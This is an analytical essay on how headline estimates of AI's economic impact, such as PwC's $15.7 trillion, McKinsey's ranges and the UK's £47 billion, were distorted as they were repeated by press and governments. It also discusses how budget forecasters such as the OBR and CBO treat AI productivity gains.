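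PwC itself dropped these qualifications when it addressed the press. PwC's Romanian office wrote in its version of the press release, issued on 13 July 2017, that AI "will contribute $15.7 trillion to the global economy in 2030". The release doesn't give the price year or the baseline, and its note on methods leaves out the warning about growth predictions.

Journalists mostly followed the release. The Global Treasurer's *PwC sees AI boosting global growth* (2017) repeated that world GDP "will be 14% higher". fDi Intelligence, which covers foreign investment, wrote that PwC "predicts" the gain and spread it over "the next 15 years", although the $15.7 trillion is extra output in 2030 alone. ITPro's *AI may eat jobs, but it'll boost GDP* said PwC "promises global productivity gains of 14%". In South Africa, Malinga's *AI to drive global GDP gains of $15.7tn* (2017) also attributed the whole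 14 per cent to productivity. PwC had put the productivity gain at 5.8 per cent and attributed the rest to better products, so both articles more than doubled its productivity figure.

The missing words fit in a single sentence, so lack of space does not explain their absence. In a short text that the University of Pretoria (2018) posted on its website, PwC included both the upper limit and a price basis when it wrote that AI and robotics "could contribute up to 14%" to world GDP, or around $15 trillion "at today's values".

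By September 2025, PwC's eight-year-old estimate was being credited to other organizations. The Federation of Indian Chambers of Commerce & Industry (FICCI) and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a competitor of PwC, used it in a white paper called *The Global AI Race*. The brokerage Muthoot Securities' *AI to add $15.7 trillion to global GDP by 2030* (2025) credited the number to a "FICCI-BCG report" in its headline. Free Press Journal's *AI Likely To Add $15.7 Trillion To Global GDP By 2030* presented the possible gain as likely. Anyone who saw only these headlines would take the estimate for new research.

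PwC's $15.7 trillion estimate is in 2016 dollars. US prices rose by about a third between 2016 and 2025, so the same sum would be around $21 trillion in 2025 dollars. Leaving out the price year therefore makes the claim look smaller than it was. PwC's usual comparison is also out of date. In 2017, $15.7 trillion was more than China and India produced together, but China alone now produces more than that.

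Lenz, an automated fact-checking website, lists a January 2026 World Economic Forum article that still uses the number. The article restores "up to" but describes the gain as 14 per cent "of global GDP". PwC's 14 per cent is an increase on the baseline of $114 trillion, and the gain is 12 per cent of the resulting $130 trillion. Lenz also lists a 2025 report by the Emerging Technology Association that dates the estimate to 2023, six years too late.

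| Date | Source | Wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | PwC, report | "could be up to 14% higher in 2030" | Original |
| July 2017 | PwC, press release | "will be 14% higher in 2030" | An upper limit becomes a forecast |
| September 2017 | Malinga | "will contribute around $15.7 trillion" | Productivity gets all the credit |
| September 2025 | Muthoot Securities | "projected to add nearly USD 15.7 trillion" | FICCI and BCG become the source |
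| January 2026 | World Economic Forum, listed by Lenz | "up to 14% of global GDP" | An increase becomes a share |

### Countries without AI in the model

PwC's estimate is least meaningful for places where its model included no AI. AI Expo Africa reproduced the press release for an African audience, including its explanation that developing countries would gain less than 6 per cent of GDP because they would adopt AI much more slowly. But PwC disclosed in its technical report of February 2018 that the model included no AI adoption in Africa. The press release therefore presented a gap in the data as a forecast about African businesses.

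The mistake predates the release. *Sizing the prize*, published eight months before the technical report, gives the same explanation beside its map of regional gains. That explanation is at least partly fair for Latin America, because PwC did estimate adoption there.

The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay made a different error by describing the $6.6 trillion and $9.1 trillion parts of the gain as "revenue from AI". Both figures are additions to GDP, most of which would go to firms and workers that use AI, not to the companies that sell it.

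FICCI and BCG used the $15.7 trillion estimate to urge action on AI, but India's only gains in that estimate came from trading with countries that had adopted AI.

### One Indian report and three totals

*AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), a report by the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, uses McKinsey's largest total, a potential $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year with no date attached. In the report, AI "is expected to add" $17 trillion to $26 trillion to the world economy over the next decade. This wording turns a potential into an expectation and adds a time frame. It also omits "a year", so a reader could take the figure for a ten-year total, which would make the annual value only a tenth as large.

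McKinsey was involved closely enough in the report to have prevented this. NITI Aayog thanks the firm for providing analysis, and two McKinsey partners sat on the report's expert council.

The figure for India also changed as it was repeated. NITI Aayog calculates that the country's GDP would reach $6.6 trillion in 2035 if it keeps growing by 5.7 per cent a year, and $8.3 trillion if growth rises to the government's target of 8 per cent. AI is supposed to close 30 to 35 per cent of this $1.7 trillion gap through wider use in industry, at least 20 to 30 per cent through better research and development, and another 15 to 20 per cent through technology services. Together, these shares come to 65 to 85 per cent, or roughly $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion.

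News organisations got three different headlines out of this:

| Source | AI's addition to India's GDP by 2035 | What the sum represents |
|---|---|---|
| IBEF's *Increased adoption of AI can add US$ 500-600 billion to GDP* (2025) | $500bn to $600bn | Wider use of AI in industry |
| Entrepreneur India's *AI Could Add up to USD 1.7 Trillion to India’s Economy* (2025) | up to $1.7tn | The whole growth gap |
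| IANS's *AI could add $1.9 trillion to Indian economy by 2035* | up to $1.9tn | More than the whole growth gap |

IBEF, a trust that promotes Indian business abroad, was the most accurate, since 30 to 35 per cent of $1.7 trillion is $510 billion to $595 billion. The news agency IANS quoted the figures of $6.6 trillion and $8.3 trillion, which differ by only $1.7 trillion and so contradict its own headline.

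The Indian government attributed the whole growth gap to AI. *Transforming India with AI* (2025), published by the government's Press Information Bureau on 12 October, lists "AI could add $1.7 trillion to India's economy by 2035" among its key takeaways, and the bureau repeated the line on 30 December. The figure may have spread partly because it is easy to mistake for India's share of AI's value worldwide. NITI Aayog also suggests that India could capture 10 to 15 per cent of that value, and a tenth of $17 trillion happens to be $1.7 trillion as well.

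A day later, IBEF's *AI could add US$ 1.7 trillion to India's economy by 2035* (2025) described the sum as the government's estimate and converted it to Rs 1,42,390 crore. A crore is ten million, so this is about 1.4 trillion rupees, or $16 billion, which is too small by a factor of about 100. Within four months, a figure that measured the gap between a trend and a growth target was being presented as an official estimate of AI's value.

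### From savings to revenue and growth

McKinsey's figures are easy to misread because use-case value is an unfamiliar quantity. In 2023, Gordon and Murray's headline in Fortune gave only the top of McKinsey's range of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion. Fox Business' *Generative AI will add trillions to global economy* changed McKinsey's "could" to "will".

*AI's Economic Potential Could Reach $25.6 Trillion, McKinsey Predicts* (O'Sullivan, 2023) went further, saying that the global AI market "could soon rake in" $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year. This treats the customers' gains as the suppliers' revenue. If a bank saves $30 million in its call centre and pays $2 million for the software, McKinsey's estimate concerns the bank's savings, while the AI market takes in $2 million. An investor who confused the two would greatly overvalue AI companies.

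The most drastic change appeared on the website of MIT's business school. In *A new look at the economics of AI*, an article on Acemoglu's paper, Walsh gives Goldman Sachs' forecast for world GDP, then adds, "Or it will grow between $17.1 and $25.6 trillion annually". World GDP was about $100 trillion when McKinsey published the figures, so growth of that size would start at 17 to 26 per cent a year, which is the range of the explosive-growth models. McKinsey's own estimate for generative AI was 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points of productivity growth. An OODA Loop newsletter item, also titled *A new look at the economics of AI*, then reproduced Walsh's sentence word for word.

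Acemoglu's paper contains a related error. He writes that generative AI could give the world economy "a boost as large as $17.1 to $25.6 trillion", on top of earlier estimates for automation. But that total covers all AI and analytics, and generative AI accounts for only about a third of it. The sentence is still in the version that *Economic Policy* published in October 2024, after revision and review. The error does not affect his own calculation, which uses none of McKinsey's numbers, but it makes the gap between his forecast and McKinsey's look larger than it is.

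Acemoglu also turns scenarios into predictions. In a footnote, he writes that Korinek and Suh "predict" GDP growth of 100 per cent over ten years in their baseline and "entertain the possibility" of 300 per cent. Korinek and Suh presented both cases as illustrations.

### Goldman Sachs' caveat and the 300 million jobs

*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of published estimates, quotes Goldman Sachs as writing that generative AI "could eventually" raise world GDP by 7 per cent. But Acemoglu writes in his introduction that the bank "predicts" this increase, and Walsh writes in his article that AI "will" cause it. Neither sentence indicates that Hatzius and colleagues considered the result too uncertain to include in the bank's own baseline forecasts at the time.

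Repetition distorted the bank's figure for jobs more. The 300 million full-time jobs in the 2023 note measure exposure to AI, not job losses. If AI could do half of an accountant's tasks and half of a paralegal's, the two would together count as one exposed job, although both may stay employed and get more work done.

In March 2023, Forbes published an article by Jack Kelly headlined *Goldman Sachs Predicts 300 Million Jobs Will Be Lost Or Degraded By Artificial Intelligence*. "Degraded" could include jobs that survive, but many later retellings mentioned only job losses.

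Job figures are especially easy to confuse because many of the verbs used to describe them have similar meanings. In its technical report, PwC estimated that AI would "impact" 326 million jobs by 2030. The number is close to Goldman Sachs's, but it refers to jobs that would come to depend on AI, including new ones. Someone who cited both as estimates of job losses would seem to have two sources that agree, but neither estimated job losses.

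### Low estimates lose their caveats too

Acemoglu hedges his estimate at least as carefully as PwC did. He calls it an "illustrative exercise" with "back-of-the-envelope numbers", and he puts the TFP gain at "no more than" 0.66 per cent. Walsh's article displays the result in large type as a gain that "will be only 0.7%". This turns an upper limit into a forecast, as happened with PwC's figure, and the word "only" makes the gain sound small. Walsh is more careful in the text below, where he explains that the result would change considerably if AI affected more tasks or made new discoveries.

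AI Frontiers likewise stated in May 2026 that Acemoglu "projects that AI will boost US productivity by 0.71%". His April 2024 draft gave that figure as an upper limit ("no more than"). He had lowered it to 0.66 per cent in the published paper, a year and a half before the AI Frontiers article.

The same article attributes to him the view that AI exposure "is limited to just 5% of output". The 5 per cent is his figure for tasks worth automating, not for exposure. Confusing the two turns his argument about costs into one about what AI can do, which a reader who has watched AI improve since 2023 would reject much more readily.

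The article mixed up its units and reported a 250-fold gap as a 25-fold one. The error should have been easy to catch, because the opening paragraph puts the range of forecasts at 0.1 to 30 per cent a year, a factor of 300. It understated the disagreement that the article set out to explain, so mistakes of this kind do not always make a story more dramatic.

### Why the number outlasts the words around it

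*What Is News?* (2001), Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill's study of the main stories in three British newspapers, lists magnitude, surprise, and good or bad news among the qualities that get a story published. A gain of $15.7 trillion has all three, and adding "up to" weakens each of them.

Much of the change also happens in press releases. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 releases from British universities with the original studies and the resulting news stories. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81 per cent of the stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when it did not. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, and it covers health research, not economics. But the PwC case fits the pattern closely, because the firm removed "up to" before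 most journalists saw the estimate.

PwC had offices in 157 countries, and each could offer its local press a finished story with a local expert. The Romanian version of its press release attributes a remark that AI's value in helping businesses is "large, if not larger than automation" to Florin Deaconescu, a partner at PwC Romania. fDi Intelligence, ITPro and AI Expo Africa attribute the same words to Anand Rao, the firm's global head of AI.

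A date probably also helps a figure get repeated. "By 2030" suits any speech or strategy with a 2030 target, and it will keep the figure in use until then. McKinsey's total had no date, but NITI Aayog added one. The decimal point in $15.7 trillion makes the figure look more precise, although PwC's own tests gave results as low as $11.2 trillion.

When a figure is repeated often enough, people start to treat the repetition as evidence. Steven Greenberg's *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) traced citations among papers on a muscle disease and found that authors had turned a hypothesis into an accepted fact by citing one another, without new data. The fact-checking site Lenz provides a small example from this debate. It had AI systems argue for and against the claim that PwC's figures are what AI "is projected to contribute". One system counted the World Economic Forum,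 the OECD and the International Monetary Fund as independent corroboration, and its opponent pointed out that all three were quoting PwC. Lenz rated the claim "Mostly True", which is fair if the question is whether PwC published the projection, but the rating doesn't show whether the projection is sound.

### What the producers sell

PwC, which sells advice on using AI, wrote *Sizing the prize* for companies deciding whether to invest. It told them that "doing nothing is not a feasible option" and ended by inviting them to ask for a consultation. On the last page, it disclaimed responsibility for anything readers did in reliance on the report. PwC's consulting arm, Strategy&, still publishes estimates of AI's impact alongside offers of its services. The contents page of its 2025 outlook for South Africa, *On the brink of fourth industrial revolution*, lists AI's potential impact on world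 growth on page 5 and "How we can help with AI upskilling" on page 13.

McKinsey also advises companies and governments on AI, as its work for NITI Aayog shows. Goldman Sachs earns fees when technology companies raise money, and Anthropic sells the product whose value it estimated. All three gain if customers or investors expect AI to be worth a lot.

A firm's commercial interest is a reason to check its figures but not enough to reject them. PwC published enough of its method for outsiders to find the weak elasticities, and Goldman Sachs reported in 2026 that it could find no link between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, a result that did not serve that interest. The interest is easier to see in the choice of headline figure. PwC ran four versions of its 2017 model and advertised the largest result.

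Acemoglu has no AI services to sell, and the Hewlett Foundation, a charity, supported his paper. But Walsh reports that he wants the industry to stop concentrating on human-like chatbots and build tools that give electricians, nurses and teachers reliable information. A low forecast for AI on its present course strengthens that case, so it deserves the same checking as a consultancy's high forecast.

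People usually defend the large figures by pointing out that they were labelled as scenarios or potentials. That defence is fair for Korinek and Suh, whose illustrations other people turned into predictions, and for Hatzius and colleagues, who stated their conditions and doubts in the note itself. It also holds for PwC's *Sizing the prize*, though the box with the warning is on page 9, but not for a press release in which PwC replaced "could be up to" with "will be". McKinsey labelled its 2023 total as a potential, but two years later it helped produce the report in which the Indian government expected that total within a decade.

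## How governments use the figures

Since January 2025, the British government has published three estimates of what AI could add to the national economy: £47 billion a year, £400 billion by 2030, and £55 billion to £140 billion by 2030. The forecasters whose figures it must use for its budgets assume a much smaller gain.

### How a growth rate became £47 billion

The UK government gave the first figure on 13 January 2025, when it launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a list of 50 recommendations by the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford. Its press release, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), says AI could add up to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth if the country fully embraces it, worth "up to an average £47 billion" a year over a decade.

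The 1.5-point figure comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In notes at the end of the release, the government explains that the figure in pounds is based on separate calculations and is not an official IMF estimate. It also warns there that the effect depends on how widely AI develops and spreads, and that the gains could come gradually. The OECD's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a database entry from when the plan was still in preparation, includes both warnings in the same sentence as the IMF figure.

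The release does not show how the government got from 1.5 points to £47 billion, but a simple calculation gives the same answer. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body that makes the forecasts for British budgets, put debt interest in 2025–26 at £109 billion, or 3.5 per cent of GDP (*Economic and fiscal outlook*, 2026). That implies a GDP of about £3.1 trillion, and 1.5 per cent of that is £47 billion. Officials in January 2025 had to use an earlier GDP figure, so the exact match may be luck.

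If this is what they did, £47 billion is the gain from one year of faster growth and, like the Facebook-funded estimate of 2016, leaves out gains carried over from earlier years. With those included, the economy would be about £500 billion larger by the tenth year, and the gain would average about £270 billion a year over the decade, nearly six times the published figure.

The government may instead have assumed that the gains would build up slowly. An average gain of £47 billion a year would then require only about 0.27 percentage points of extra growth a year, much less than the 1.5 points quoted beside it.

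### The other British totals

Clifford used a different number in the plan itself, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), where he writes that adopting AI could add £400 billion to the UK economy by 2030. If he means extra output in the year 2030, annual growth would have to be about 2.4 percentage points higher for five years, well above the IMF's maximum. If he means the total over those five years, about 0.9 points would be enough.

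For the third estimate, the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* converts the OECD's range for Britain, 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, into £55 billion to £140 billion of extra gross value added (GDP before taxes on products) by 2030. These figures are higher than the earlier £47 billion a year because they carry each year's gain into the next, even though the top of the OECD's range is below the IMF's 1.5 points. Calculated the same way, the IMF's maximum would come to about £240 billion after five years.

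Consultancies can get larger totals from lower rates by adding up the years. BCG's *The UK's £1 trillion AI opportunity methodology* starts from 0.3 to 0.8 points a year and reaches £400 billion to £1 trillion over a decade. The higher total assumes that the most exposed industries build AI into their daily work instead of just buying off-the-shelf tools. BCG's top rate is about half the IMF's, but its headline total is more than twenty times the government's £47 billion.

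The table puts the rates on a common basis, an economy of £3.1 trillion that does not otherwise grow.

| Estimate | Extra growth per year | Gain from one year | Extra output in the tenth year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, maximum | 1.5 pp | £47bn | £500bn | £2.7tn |
| OECD, high | 1.3 pp | £40bn | £430bn | £2.3tn |
| BCG, high | 0.8 pp | £25bn | £260bn | £1.4tn |
| OECD, low | 0.4 pp | £12bn | £130bn | £0.7tn |
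| BCG, low | 0.3 pp | £9bn | £95bn | £0.5tn |

BCG's own totals are about a quarter lower than the ones in the last column, probably because it expects the boost to build up gradually.

### Why the budget forecast is lower

The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) assumes that AI will add 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth by the end of its five-year forecast. If the boost rises evenly to that level, output in 2030 will be about 0.6 per cent, or £19 billion, higher. That is about a third of the lowest figure in the government's newest range.

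Much of the difference comes from timing, because a five-year forecast ends before most of the expected gain arrives. The OBR expects the effect to grow as more firms adopt AI. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that the OBR thinks the boost could reach 0.8 points within ten years, mostly in the second half of that period. That is as high as BCG's top rate and well inside the OECD's range.

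The 0.2 points are also a central estimate, while the 1.5 points are a maximum that assumes full adoption. Britain is far from full adoption. The OBR cites an official survey from September 2026 in which 30 per cent of businesses used some form of AI, up from 15 per cent two years earlier. A later IMF staff paper on Britain (IMF, 2026) is more specific about the obstacles. It says the gains depend on infrastructure, finance, regulation, skills and openness to trade, and finds bottlenecks in all five.

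AI is only one factor in the OBR's forecast. In the same November 2025 report, the OBR cut its estimate of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent a year, partly because of weaker trade and an ageing population. It also expected AI to raise productivity less over five years than computers and the internet did before 2008. A minister can therefore promise a boost from AI without contradicting a lower official growth forecast.

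Despite the doubling of adoption, the OBR in October 2026 kept its forecast that total factor productivity growth will reach 0.8 per cent in 2030. Output per worker had been rising faster in information technology and professional services, as you would expect if AI were helping, but it had also sped up in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably matters less. The OBR's figure is not an outlier compared with research by Jonathan Haskel, one of the three people responsible for the forecast, with Carol Corrado and others, which puts AI's contribution in Europe at about 0.3 points a year.

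Mistakes in a budget forecast are also expensive. *Trend setters*, from the Resolution Foundation, a think tank on living standards, calculates that lowering productivity growth by 0.2 points a year would worsen the public finances by £14 billion in 2029–30, equal to about 2p on the basic rate of income tax. The OBR's AI boost starts smaller and builds up, so it is worth perhaps half as much by then. Even that is large next to the £15 billion by which the OBR expected the government to meet its main borrowing rule in October 2026.

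The OBR also estimates that productivity growth 0.5 points above its forecast could reduce annual borrowing by up to £50 billion. If that effect scales proportionally, replacing the OBR's AI assumption of 0.2 points with the IMF's 1.5 would reduce annual borrowing by roughly £130 billion. That is more than the deficit the OBR forecasts for 2031–32, so the choice of AI assumption could determine whether a budget appears to balance.

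British chancellors cannot choose the gains from AI assumed in official forecasts, because the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes those judgements. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked the Treasury to request a scenario in which AI speeds up productivity growth. Treasury minister Emma Reynolds replied that all such judgements are for the OBR (HM Treasury, *Economic Situation*, 2025). Asked separately whether the chancellor assumes gains from AI in her economic modelling, the Treasury again pointed to the OBR (HM Treasury, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

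### The Congressional Budget Office

The United States has a similar division. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget projections for Congress, expects productivity to grow faster in the later years of its early-2026 projections as generative AI spreads. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts the boost at 0.1 points over 2026 to 2036. That is half the OBR's figure for its final year and close to Acemoglu's estimate.

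The CBO expects the whole economy to grow by 1.8 per cent a year, while the administration expects 3.0 per cent. After ten years, the economy would be about 12 per cent larger under the administration's forecast, and tax revenue would be correspondingly higher. AI can't account for all of that difference, because the CBO also expects lower immigration to slow growth.

Lawder and Cowan report that expected productivity gains from AI are central to the administration's demands for lower interest rates, and that Kevin Warsh, the nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, adopted the argument too. If the economy can produce more with the same workers, the central bank can allow more spending without causing inflation. The CBO's estimate of a small boost weakens that case. AI investment also pushes interest rates up, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centres compete with everyone else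 for loans. The OBR notes that some commentators partly blame AI investment for the recent rise in government borrowing costs.

### Whether large estimates distort priorities

Many people worry that inflated estimates lead governments to spend too much on AI or regulate it too little. Showing this requires evidence that a figure contributed to a decision and that ministers would have decided differently if it had been smaller. A document that quotes a large figure is not enough to show either.

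For British data centres, the evidence shows only that the figures were quoted. Clifford recommended "AI Growth Zones", where data centres get faster planning approval and better access to electricity, and a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity. In its reply, published the same day, the UK government argued that the zones would bring private investment and local benefits, and that more computing capacity was needed to keep pace with demand. Neither argument depends on £47 billion or £400 billion. A year later, the government reported in a progress review that it had designated five zones and committed £2 billion to computing.

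Clifford's broader argument doesn't depend on a precise estimate either. He calls investment in AI an "asymmetric bet" because he thinks the country would lose more by preparing too little than by preparing too much. Someone who expected only a tenth of his £400 billion could still agree.

He does use the £400 billion as a reason in one place. It opens his section on adoption by private firms, where he recommends several ways "to capture the benefits", including appointing AI champions for key industries. The government appointed them, and by the time it replied to their plans, it was quoting £55 billion to £140 billion. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, still wanted a response "every bit as ambitious" as the pace of AI. The lower figure did not make the government less keen, which suggests that the size of the estimate had little influence. This is weak evidence, though, because governments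 rarely abandon a programme they have just started.

India's growth target is unlikely to have come from an AI estimate, because NITI Aayog started from the target and then worked out AI's share. The American argument over interest rates is the closest case to AI figures driving policy, since AI is an explicit reason for demanding lower rates. But President Trump also called for lower rates in his first term, years before ChatGPT, so he would probably want them anyway.

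In the same document, the British government agreed to ask regulators with significant AI work to report publicly on how they promote innovation, and promised to consult on a law to protect people from critical risks of the most powerful models. The same economic estimates accompanied both decisions, so they can't by themselves explain why ministers chose this mix of promotion and regulation.

More fundamentally, national totals are the wrong figures for most of these decisions. A hospital in Leeds can use AI that runs in a data centre in Norway, and Britain keeps most of the benefit. To judge a growth zone, ministers need to know how much of the gain Britain would lose without it, which the totals don't measure. The investment figures are more relevant but also need care. The press release credits one company, Vantage, with over 11,500 jobs from £12 billion of data centres. According to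 the notes, more than 10,000 of these are construction jobs spread over a decade, and the centres would need only a little over 1,500 people to run them, which works out at about £8 million of investment for each lasting job.

Expected savings in public services could do more direct damage, because a finance ministry can deduct them from a department's budget. The launch press release includes a claim from the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, that AI could generate up to £40 billion a year in public-sector productivity gains and savings. The Global Government Forum's *Measuring up*, a review of such studies, finds that researchers rarely count the technology's lifetime costs. Some studies ask employees how much time they saved without letting them answer that a task took longer.

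Even a real saving of time may not save money. If AI frees a fifth of the working day for 100 benefits officers, the department can process more claims or employ fewer people, but it can't count the same hours towards both. If ministers cut the budget in advance based on a survey, the estimate would clearly have distorted their decision. The review shows that this risk is real, but its criticisms concern how people measure savings, not whether ministers have already made such cuts.

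### The risk of planning on a small number

A small productivity gain can accompany a large upheaval in employment, so a government that expects AI to add 0.07 points a year would be wrong to conclude that it can wait, even if the figure is correct. If AI took over a tenth of all work at a cost 5 per cent below that of the people who did it, Hulten's theorem implies that total productivity would rise by only 0.5 per cent (0.10 × 0.05).

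British estimates of displacement are moderate so far. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* puts about half of exposed workers in jobs where AI is more likely to help them and half in jobs where it is more likely to take over tasks. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* expects unemployment caused by AI to peak in the low hundreds of thousands, then fall as new jobs appear. An increase of 300,000 would be less than 1 per cent of the UK labour force of about 36 million.

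But the institute calls this a best guess and stresses the uncertainty. An effect five times as large would put 1.5 million people out of work, nearly doubling the number of unemployed. That is plausible if AI comes to do most desk work within a few years, which is the assumption in the fast-growth models.

Tax revenue could also suffer, even in a growing economy. The OBR notes that Britain taxes income from work more heavily than any other tax base. Suppose an economy has output of 100, of which 60 goes to workers, taxed at 40 per cent, and 40 goes to owners of capital, taxed at 20 per cent. The government collects 32. If AI then raises output to 110, but workers' income falls to 50 and capital income rises to 60, the government still collects 32, although the economy is a tenth larger and more people need unemployment benefits.

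Tax revenue depends partly on who earns the income, and official forecasts already reflect this. In November 2025, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) lowered its forecast for real growth but raised its forecast for tax receipts in 2029–30 by £16 billion. The higher receipts came partly from higher inflation and frozen tax thresholds, and partly from an expectation that more of the nation's income would go to workers and consumer spending. If AI shifted income towards profits instead, a forecaster could predict growth correctly and still overestimate revenue.

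Preparation also takes time, so a government that waited until productivity statistics showed a boom would be several years late. Clifford found that the last government-funded survey of the AI labour market dated from 2020 and that the official skills dashboard still used 2019 data. The government set autumn 2027 as its date for helping universities expand AI teaching, and most students who start a degree then will graduate in 2030 or later.

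Low estimates may influence decisions more than high ones do, because official forecasters put them directly into budgets. The OBR's 0.2 points and the CBO's 0.1 points affect how much a government thinks it can spend, while the £47 billion appears in a press release. This doesn't show that low estimates have left either country unprepared. Clifford's recommendations on retraining went ahead even though the budget forecast assumed very little gain from AI.

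### Planning with several scenarios

Budgets need a single central forecast, since a government can't set three different tax rates for the same year, but other plans don't need one. The OBR published two alternatives alongside its central forecast in November 2025. Productivity growth reaches 1.5 per cent a year in the better one, because AI helps more and past shocks fade faster, and stays at 0.5 per cent in the worse one. *2026 Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (Josephs and Miles, 2026) likewise uses several scenarios for the OBR's fifty-year projections, which it presents as illustrations, not forecasts.

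Scenarios that vary only productivity would miss the case in which output rises and wages fall. A useful set for AI has to include it:

| Scenario | Effect on the public finances | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds little by 2031 | Close to the OBR's central forecast, or slightly worse | Don't deduct AI savings from budgets before they arrive |
| Productivity growth is 0.5 points above forecast | Borrowing up to £50bn a year lower | Decide in advance how much of the windfall to save |
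| Output rises but income from work falls | Tax revenue stagnates and benefit claims rise | Expand retraining and draft changes to the taxation of profits |

Comparing the rows helps a government decide which policies to act on now and which to delay. Better labour-market data would be useful in every row, so a government can start collecting it now. A large permanent tax cut would be affordable only in the middle row, so it should wait for evidence. A government can draft changes to the tax system now, since drafting takes little effort, but should hold off on passing them because acting too early could discourage investment.

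A government also needs to decide what evidence would make it act. Payroll records and tax receipts arrive monthly, much sooner than reliable productivity figures, but they are hard to interpret. The OBR finds that the weakness in British employment comes from firms hiring fewer people, not from more people leaving their jobs. Companies might be using AI instead of recruiting, but employers also face higher payroll taxes and a higher minimum wage.

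When a document quotes an estimate, readers should be able to tell whether it is a maximum or a central forecast, what it measures, and whether a sum of money refers to one year or several. They also need the date, the assumed level of adoption and the baseline, and they should know who paid for the work. All of this can fit into a few sentences. The British government could have written in January 2025:

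> The IMF estimates that AI could raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year if firms adopt it fully. After ten years at that rate, output would be about 16 per cent higher than without AI. The gains could take longer to arrive, and we have not estimated what share of them depends on this plan.

The last clause matters most for a policy document. If the government did have such an estimate, it should come first, because it covers the part of the gain that the government's decision can change.
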